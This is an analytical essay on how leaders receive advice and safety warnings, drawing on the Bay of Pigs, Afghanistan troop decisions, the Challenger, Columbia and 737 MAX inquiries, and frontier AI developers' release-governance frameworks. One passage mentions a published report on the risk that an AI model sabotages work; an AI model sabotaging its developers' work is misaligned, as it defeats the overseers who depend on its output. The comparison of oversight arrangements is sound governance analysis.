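In January 1961, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was preparing to land about a thousand Cuban exiles near the town of Trinidad to bring down Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs had not written the plan, but the new administration needed their view of the plan's military prospects. Members of their staff attended a CIA briefing on 31 January, and the Chiefs sent Secretary of Defense McNamara their evaluation on 3 February. The Office of the Historian has published the full text as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

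The Chiefs gave the plan a favourable assessment, with many qualifications. They expected the landing to succeed even against light opposition. But they called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and predicted they would fail against moderate, determined resistance. Only 18 of the ground force's 826 men had supply duties, and the rifle companies had never practised a landing from the sea. Without a popular uprising or large reinforcements, Castro's army could eventually destroy the force. The Chiefs still concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

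A busy civilian could easily have read those words as encouragement. In *Bay of Pigs* (1979), the journalist Peter Wyden reported that David Gray, the general who briefed the Chiefs on the plan, had meant odds of about 30 to 70. Stating the odds as a number would have made misunderstanding less likely, but it would not have made the estimate more reliable.

The Chiefs depended on the CIA for information, just as Kennedy depended on the Chiefs. They told McNamara that their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on second- and third-hand reports, and recommended sending officers to see for themselves. The CIA agreed on 8 February. But officers inspecting the exiles could not find out whether Cubans would revolt, which the Chiefs had said would decide the outcome. The CIA had predicted that a sizeable number of volunteers would come forward, but the Chiefs could not estimate how many.

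Kennedy thought a landing at Trinidad would be too conspicuous, so the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs considered this the best of the new alternatives but less likely to succeed than Trinidad. They had also taken some comfort in the original plan because a defeated force could retreat into nearby mountains and join the guerrillas there. The Bay of Pigs was some 80 miles from those mountains, with swamps in between. By asking for a quieter landing, Kennedy had removed a safeguard that made the first plan acceptable. Hirsch and Shotts described this problem more generally, noting that experts' work on one proposal may be of little use once someone changes it.

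The exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy had cancelled an air strike planned for the morning of the landing. According to the CIA's *The Taylor Committee Investigation of the Bay of Pigs*, agency staff were still complaining more than twenty years later that they had taken the blame for a political decision that guaranteed defeat. The cancellation hurt the exiles, who needed control of the air. But the Chiefs had warned that Castro's army could eventually win even if the landing succeeded, and no uprising followed.

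Kennedy reacted by bringing Taylor into the White House as an adviser to watch over military matters for him. In June he also sent the chairman a directive on the Joint Chiefs' relations with the president in Cold War operations (printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*). He wanted the Chiefs to advise him directly and to consider more than the military side of a problem.

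### Troop numbers for Afghanistan

When Barack Obama became president in January 2009, the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense, Robert Gates, had already approved a request for 30,000 more troops in Afghanistan. *Obama Nixed Full Surge After Quizzing Brass* (Global Issues, 2009) reported that Obama questioned the Chiefs and then agreed to only part of the request. By autumn he had ordered an increase of 21,000, and the new commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, was asking for more.

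McChrystal's numbers came from a "troop-to-task" analysis, in which planners list what has to be done and work out how many soldiers each task needs. According to an Air University study, he restricted most of this work to a small group of hand-picked planners because he feared that leaks would look like an attempt to put public pressure on the president. As a result, few people outside the group could check the assumptions during the analysis.

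Suppose such a team lists 40 districts, assigns 800 soldiers to each, and adds a quarter for support, for a total of 40,000. If the president offers 30,000, the planners can answer that ten districts will go unprotected. He can easily check the multiplication, but to challenge the figure of 800 or the list of districts, he would have to know whether 400 soldiers would be enough in a quiet district, or whether some districts could be left to the Afghan police.

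McChrystal's troop request gave Obama three options, according to *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* (ABC News, 2009). Obama could send no additional troops, which the document described as high risk, or send 40,000, or send far more. McChrystal recommended 40,000, and ABC noted that the armed forces could hardly have supported the largest option. A later PBS (2009) report gave the range as about 10,000 to about 80,000. Including extremes on either side can make the preferred choice look moderate, but it can also honestly show what more or fewer troops would achieve. McChrystal's intent cannot be inferred from the options alone.

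Obama kept asking for more choices. By 11 November he had four, ranging from fewer than 10,000 troops to 40,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options*. Another PBS (2009) report described one of them, 34,000 troops, as the Pentagon's favourite. Obama lost his temper at a meeting that day. HuffPost wrote that he wanted a way out of the war and felt his advisers were steering him towards a single result. He later told aides that military leaders were "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted".

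Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010) describes an option that nearly failed to reach President Obama. At Vice President Joe Biden's request, General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had drawn up a smaller plan for about 20,000 troops. Woodward reported that the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, did not want it sent to the White House, and that Obama had to ask for it. Woodward relied heavily on interviews with participants who had reasons to defend their own roles. If his account is right, though, Obama got the option only because someone outside the normal chain had heard of it.

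By late November, Gates, Mullen and others had settled on two options between 30,000 and nearly 40,000 troops, as Reuters (2009) reported in *How Obama's Afghan strategy is shaping up*. Combined with trainers from allied countries, either option would largely give McChrystal the 40,000 he had recommended. On 1 December, Obama announced that he would send 30,000. With the 21,000 from earlier that year, the total was 51,000, well above the request he had cut in February.

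Judging by the troop number, the military seems to have gotten most of what it wanted. But Obama also announced that withdrawals would begin in July 2011, a condition McChrystal had not requested. Obama may have come to believe that 30,000 troops was the right number. Either way, refusing the request would have been politically risky, because McChrystal's warning of possible failure had leaked in September and critics could have blamed Obama for any later defeat.

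### How far should civilians intervene?

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that officers should have wide autonomy in military matters. In return, they would stay out of politics and obey the civilian government, which would set the aims. He called this objective civilian control. He thought civilians who tried to control the armed forces by drawing them into politics would weaken both military skill and obedience.

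The move from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs supports his worry about civilians who adjust a military plan without understanding it. His division of labour works less well for the SIOP. The choice between a 70% and a 90% chance of destroying a target was political as well as professional, because the higher figure meant roughly twice as many weapons and so more deaths. A president who treated the choice as purely professional would have left a political decision to the military.

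Eliot Cohen took nearly the opposite view in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals closely, sometimes about details of equipment and tactics. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian may ask about anything and has the last word.

All four of Cohen's leaders were successful in war, so his cases cannot show how often probing by less able leaders makes matters worse. Kennedy's experience in September 1961 also shows a limit to questioning. He asked about the war plan's main weaknesses, but a new plan could not be ready by the following week.

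Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) applies principal-agent theory from economics to civilians and soldiers. Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, and officers decide whether to "work", doing what the civilians want in the way they want it, or to "shirk". Shirking in this sense can take considerable effort, and it includes leaking a plan, delaying an order or inflating an estimate to kill an option. Officers are more likely to shirk when their preferences differ from the civilians' and when they do not expect punishment.

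Suppose a general gains 4 by steering the president towards the plan he prefers and loses 10 if the president finds out and punishes him. He gains on average from steering as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. Closer monitoring raises that chance but takes up civilians' time. Punishing the general can also hurt the president, who may need the general's reputation to defend the war.

A president may therefore notice that military staff are steering the decision and allow it, as a superior does under Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation. But outsiders, and often the president, cannot easily distinguish shirking from sincere disagreement. McChrystal may have pressed for 40,000 troops because he thought anything less would fail.

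Feaver held that elected civilians have a right to be wrong, so an officer may not mislead them even to prevent a mistake. Payne (2023) agrees that principal-agent models capture the political nature of these decisions, but he finds that they offer relatively little guidance on what leaders can do in advance to keep military preferences from diverging from their own.

### When military advice does not prevail

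In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts found that military advisers were not generally more eager than civilians to enter a conflict, although they tended to want greater force once one had begun. They influenced presidents most when they advised against using force and least when they advised in favour of it. A president who goes to war against his generals' advice will get most of the blame if the war fails, whereas one who rejects their advice to fight may never have to show that he was right.

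Betts's findings suggest that military staffs do not usually get their way. But he compared recommendations with decisions, a method that is better at finding open disagreements than options nobody wrote down. In 1961, Kennedy could reject advice to use nuclear weapons over Berlin, but he could not order a small nuclear attack unless a staff had planned one.

Presidents have also rejected the military's preferred option. In October 1962, the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which his civilian advisers had argued for. In January 2007, George W. Bush sent more than 20,000 additional troops to Iraq, although the commander there and the Joint Chiefs had been sceptical. A retired general and a Washington think tank had helped develop the case for the increase. Both presidents therefore had worked-out alternatives from people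 outside the normal chain of command. McNamara sought a more permanent source of alternatives in the Pentagon's civilian Office of Systems Analysis.

Civilian leaders sometimes refuse a military request and then give in. In April 1965, Lyndon Johnson approved only part of a troop request for Vietnam, but he accepted the rest within weeks under pressure from the field commander and the Joint Chiefs, according to Global Issues.

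Military planners can reply that civilians often cause the narrow range of options they receive. In autumn 2009, Obama's advisers said he had to choose a strategy before settling on troop numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Obama asks military for options*. He was asking for options while his team still disagreed about the purpose of the war. Planners who do not know whether their task is to defeat an insurgency or contain it will probably fall back on the mission they already have. A National Defense University team that reviewed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan often found friction and distrust among officers, civilian officials and even the president (NDU Press, 2020).

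Military staffs often write the guidance they are supposed to follow, which limits how much clearer guidance can help. Eisenhower asked a broad question about what to target, and a study group answered with an "optimum mix" of targets. The Joint Staff then drafted a targeting policy from that study, and planners at Strategic Air Command used the policy to write the nuclear war plan, the SIOP. Because Eisenhower had approved the concept at the start, officers could cite his approval at every later stage.

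The journalist Mark Perry has made almost the reverse complaint, that American commanders too rarely tell presidents "no" or even "yes, but". Alice Hunt Friend objected in the Texas National Security Review's *Is the Pentagon at War Against America's Presidents* that he recorded officers' discontent without explaining the process behind presidents' decisions. Perry's complaint fits the Cuban landing better than the nuclear plan. In February 1961, the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara a favourable assessment of the landing even though they had identified most of its military weaknesses.

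## What did accident inquiries find about safety officials?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, that questioned the people who took part in the launch decision.

### Challenger

Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was responsible for the launch. Arnold Aldrich ranked below him and managed the shuttle programme from Houston. Each main part of the shuttle had a project manager, who ranked below Aldrich. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster rockets at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama and reported to Stanley Reinartz. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in Utah from steel segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. NASA had known since 1982 that a failed joint could destroy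 the shuttle and that the joint had no reliable backup seal.

The forecast for the night before Challenger's launch was in the low twenties Fahrenheit, about −6°C, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold rubber O-rings would seal too slowly. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, they told Marshall in a teleconference that evening not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by their reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could then have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

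Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data, and Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Thiokol's senior manager at the meeting then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision to recommend a launch. When they rejoined the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

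The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Lund himself said that the burden of proof had moved. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready, but that evening he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Because the evidence was inconclusive, this change allowed a launch that the usual rule would have stopped.

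At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later said that the seals were a matter for his own level, which had resolved it. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have treated Mulloy's silence as bad news, but Aldrich had no reason to, because he apparently did not know that the two sides had argued about the seals.

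Thomas said that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. People can easily believe this of themselves after an accident, and another decision that morning gives some reason to doubt it. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich directly that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's wording ambiguous but still considered Aldrich's decision questionable. He might also have gone ahead if he had heard about Thiokol's objection and its withdrawal together.

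### What people below them knew

Boisjoly had warned Lund in writing in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill a crew. That month, after a seal burned through on another of the boosters' joints, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Moore nor Aldrich learned that it existed. Information also disappeared from summaries. In February 1985, Thiokol named low temperature as a concern in an 18-page analysis. The analysis had been reduced to a one-page chart by the time it reached the headquarters review, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of temperature there.

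Nobody had properly assembled the temperature evidence. On the eve of the launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. Including the undamaged flights reveals a pattern. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. The pattern looks somewhat stronger than it is because the dividing line was chosen afterwards, but anyone who had charted all the flights would have had a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

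NASA's safety and quality staff had the job of finding such trends. Nobody invited them to the teleconference, and they had no representative on the team that managed the countdown. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. The Rogers Commission objected that such offices worked under the people they were supposed to check.

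The overseers also gave up some of their own information in 1983, when the programme office in Houston stopped requiring project managers to report most flight safety problems to it. Houston's safety director had submitted the change, which he later described as an attempt to streamline the system.

In its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the US House Committee on Science and Technology put less weight on communication. It agreed that Marshall should have passed on Thiokol's concerns, but blamed the accident mainly on years of poor technical judgement. It noted that all levels of management had received information about the faulty joint. In August 1985, for example, Marshall and Thiokol had briefed headquarters in detail, recommending faster work on the seals but also saying that it was safe to keep flying. The committee even thought that NASA circulated so much information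 that readers struggled to pick out what was important.

The two inquiries partly described different things. Headquarters knew that the joint was weak and could have grounded the shuttle in August 1985, but it did not know in January 1986 that the engineers who understood the joint best wanted to delay the launch.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. The foam was about two feet long and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a NASA case study (2013). The shuttle stayed in orbit for 16 days. On 1 February 2003, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

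During the flight, the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, could have ordered a closer look at the wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch, but the pictures did not show how much damage it had done. Images from military satellites or telescopes might have shown this. In an account reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the accident board counted three requests for such images by engineers or managers, and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

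Ham did not hear the engineers' reasons for wanting the images. She heard indirectly that somebody wanted them, asked around for a formal requirement, found none and ended the effort to get them. The engineers assessing the damage had sent their request through their own engineering managers, and Ham's staff did not trace it back to them. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the assessment, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he never sent it. The team then had to estimate the damage with a computer model calibrated on far smaller debris. A manager summarised the team's conclusion for Ham as no threat to safety, without most of the uncertainty.

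The board noticed the same reversal that Lund had described. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the pictures that might have shown it. Ham also believed that little could be done about a damaged wing in orbit, in which case the images would not have helped the crew. But NASA later determined for the board that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had discovered the damage early in the flight.

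NASA responded to Challenger by creating a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) nevertheless found that the shuttle's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. The board had expected to find them deeply involved at every level of management. Safety representatives attended Ham's meetings but did not press the engineers' concerns. They also depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and the headquarters safety office had no direct authority over them.

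The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical engineering authority. It would control technical requirements and decide on every waiver, get its funding from headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. NASA later set up similar technical bodies.

### Boeing 737 MAX

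The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an airliner may carry passengers in the United States. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, it extended the software to low speeds and allowed movements of up to 2.5 degrees. It sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. That year, Boeing's chief technical pilot also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told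 him about the change either.

The FAA relied on Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, to do much of the certification work. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete function. The FAA received the information in fragments, spread among different groups, and could not judge independently whether Boeing's plans for testing the software were adequate. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about MCAS's low-speed version, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.

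In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would need four. One Boeing employee was an authorised representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA. In 2016, he raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation but did not relay them to the FAA, as Business Jet Traveler reported from a congressional investigation.

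In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". After the first crash, the FAA knew what the flight-control software, MCAS, could do. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix. The FAA had reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came three months after that estimate. Better information before certification might have prevented the first crash, but the FAA already had the main facts before the second.

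### When everyone knows and nobody is alarmed

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation of the Challenger accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers at Marshall had mostly followed the rules and shared what they knew, but that over several years they and the engineers had come to see damage to the O-rings as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision to accept a little more damage looked reasonable given the previous one, and each safe return seemed to confirm the decision.

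The O-ring measurements fit her account well. The designers had expected no damage at all. After the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. By 1984, they had calculated a worst case of 90 thousandths, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 95 thousandths would still seal. They accepted this margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in another joint lost 171 thousandths, although the latest prediction for that joint was at most 70. NASA changed a leak test and continued to fly. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette.

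If Vaughan is right, sending more reports to Moore would have achieved little, because they would have described the damage as an acceptable risk. At the August 1985 briefing, headquarters saw the history of the damage and let the flights continue, which supports her view. The Columbia accident supports it too, because foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights and managers had come to regard it mainly as a repair job between missions. In such cases, an overseer needs someone who does not share the accepted view, and a member of the same team who reports to a different boss may not be enough.

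Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the final evening. That evening, Thiokol's engineers broke with the accepted view and recommended a delay, but the people who could have ordered one never heard about the recommendation. Vaughan also addressed this problem, writing about "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's levels and specialisms keep people from seeing what others know.

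### The vetoes that worked

Commissions investigate accidents, so they rarely see the occasions when an objection got through or when one failed to get through but no harm followed. Suppose managers fail to pass on a serious concern before 30% of launches, and that this has no effect on safety. About 30% of the launches that end in disaster will still have followed such a failure, and an inquiry into one of them may well blame it. Mulloy testified that NASA dealt with many problems at his level that never reached Aldrich or Moore. All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident returned safely, so withholding a problem from the two men did not usually lead to an accident.

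Cases in which officials called off a launch are missing too. The Challenger team called one off on 27 January because of high crosswinds, but the Rogers Commission mentions this only because of the accident the next day. Everyone could learn the wind speed without relying on a contractor's interpretation, which may have made that decision easier. To find out, a researcher would need to compare many cancelled and completed launches, including those cancelled for a danger that turned out not to exist.

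Research on banks can include those that avoided disaster. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of the standing of each bank's risk managers, based on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether he was among the five best-paid, how his pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured risk mainly by the average fall in the bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days.

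Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had smaller losses on those days during the crisis, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was followed by lower risk in the next.

This is better evidence than a single accident that a risk officer's standing matters, but it doesn't prove that the officers made the banks safer. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer, but it would have avoided risky mortgages even without one. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they could not assign risk officers to banks at random. Their index also combines rank, pay and the board's attention, so it cannot show whether the stronger officers knew more about the risks or only had more power to stop them.

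## Who can block an AI model, and who supplies the evidence?

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission had to work out who could have stopped the launch and what they had known. Frontier AI developers publish part of this information in advance, through safety frameworks that describe in varying detail how test results reach the people who can block a release. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, company staff normally run the tests and write up the results.

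### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing such a model.

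Before a release, staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. The framework does not name the team that writes either report.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can request more evidence, such as laboratory studies or expert attacks on the model, and ask outside specialists for their opinions. It can also propose release conditions that aren't among the options it receives.

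But the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group taking part. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive or his designee also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders. As in the British parliament's negative procedure, a decision stands unless the board acts. The committee gets its reports from the people whose decision it is reviewing. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and may report suspected violations, but the framework describes no way for them to contact the committee directly.

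In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before employees can use a new model for practical work and another before outsiders can use it. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which determinations reach either body.

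OpenAI used its own evidence to judge its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Outsiders had to rely on the company's reading of its results. But OpenAI gave a warning before it had proof of danger, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster joints would fail.

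### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's released models and some that only employees use. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks outsiders for comments too. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy does not explain what happens if they disagree.

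The decision-makers receive the employees' comments along with the report. A similar practice could have helped at NASA, where the engineers' concern about temperature was left out of a summary. It helps less if employees soften their criticism because they know the chief executive will read it.

The chief executive and the officer normally approve a report before sending it, with their decision and the employees' comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only if a comparison with the risks from other companies' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of interpreting it, which seems to include judging whether the comparison played a major role. If so, the officer helps determine whether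 the board can block a decision that the officer helped make.

The board and the trust have some other sources of information. Anthropic (2026) reported that in April 2026 the trust gained the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review, and approve the choice of reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so more people could notice an omission. Employees can report suspected violations of the policy, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director receives it directly.

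The board has less control over which tests the company runs. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and began requiring a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This avoids tying the company to outdated tests, but it makes directors less likely to know how a test works before they see its result.

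Small differences in testing method can change a result a great deal. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts will succeed about 89% of the time if testers count the best of ten independent attempts. Anthropic had disclosed the omission in an internal report and judged that it was unlikely to have hidden much, but a board that saw only the score would not have known to ask about the omission.

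Thresholds can also become harder to judge as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Despite its determination, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The board then has to rely more on soft information when a model may be close to a threshold, which is when the judgment matters most.

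### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the tests in more detail than it describes the people who act on the results. Before first releasing a new model, the company assesses how close the model is to each of several "critical capability levels", at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company also sets a lower alert threshold for each level, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

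When a model passes an alert threshold, the company studies the risk, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may change the alert threshold instead. That may be sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it also means that the people who respond to alerts can change the threshold that triggers them.

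If a model reaches a critical level, the company prepares a safety case. Later versions need a full new assessment only if they have meaningfully new or better abilities and the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A preliminary judgement therefore determines whether anyone collects the more detailed evidence.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out when the risk of a release is acceptable but does not say who decides. Its governance section is one paragraph long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. A commentary called *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin. Google (2026), in an update on its AI practices, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The company may have clear rules that it doesn't publish, but without seeing them, outsiders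 cannot tell who could have stopped a release or what evidence they would have seen.

The table summarises the three published arrangements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Company staff, sometimes outsiders | Company experts, sometimes outsiders | Company staff, sometimes outsiders |
| Writes the report | Staff, team not named | Company experts | Not named |
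| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body, but employees comment | Not named |
| Decides | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Can overrule | Board | Board and trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Not named |

### When a rival has a similar model

All three companies let their decisions depend partly on what other developers have released. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model with few safeguards, blocking a release prevents less harm.

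In the earlier example, the safety officer gained 1 from a safe release and lost 9 from an unsafe one, so she required a 90% chance that the model was safe. Suppose a rival's model would cause three-quarters of that harm anyway. Releasing an unsafe model then adds a loss of only 2.25, and the chance she requires falls to 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. She would now approve the model with a 72% chance of being safe without further testing.

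The reasoning can be sound, but the company's own staff would normally make the comparison, and the officer may know even less about the rival's model than about her own. The three frameworks guard against misuse of the argument in different ways. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model and find that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust. Google DeepMind lists the abilities and safeguards of other available models as factors in judging the risk of misuse, but specifies no extra approval for decisions that rest on them.

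The decision to continue developing a model is partly separate from the decision to release it. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The current policy commits it to delay highly capable models in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The Responsible Scaling Officer must therefore know how far ahead the company is as well as how dangerous its model is.

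### Twelve frameworks compared

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on established practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises the people responsible. The researchers gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and for each score they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

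Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and the framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 51%, so many of the stronger commitments already existed somewhere in the industry. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices combined would have scored 75%.

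The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated risk officer. Seven companies also scored 0% for internal audit, in which staff check, independently of the managers they examine, whether the company follows its own procedures. Under most frameworks, the person deciding on a release therefore had neither a senior colleague whose main job was to object nor an internal check on the reports she received.

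Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The frameworks often qualified important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, a safety officer cannot know whether to require a 90% or a 99% chance of safety, and two officers could read the same report and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

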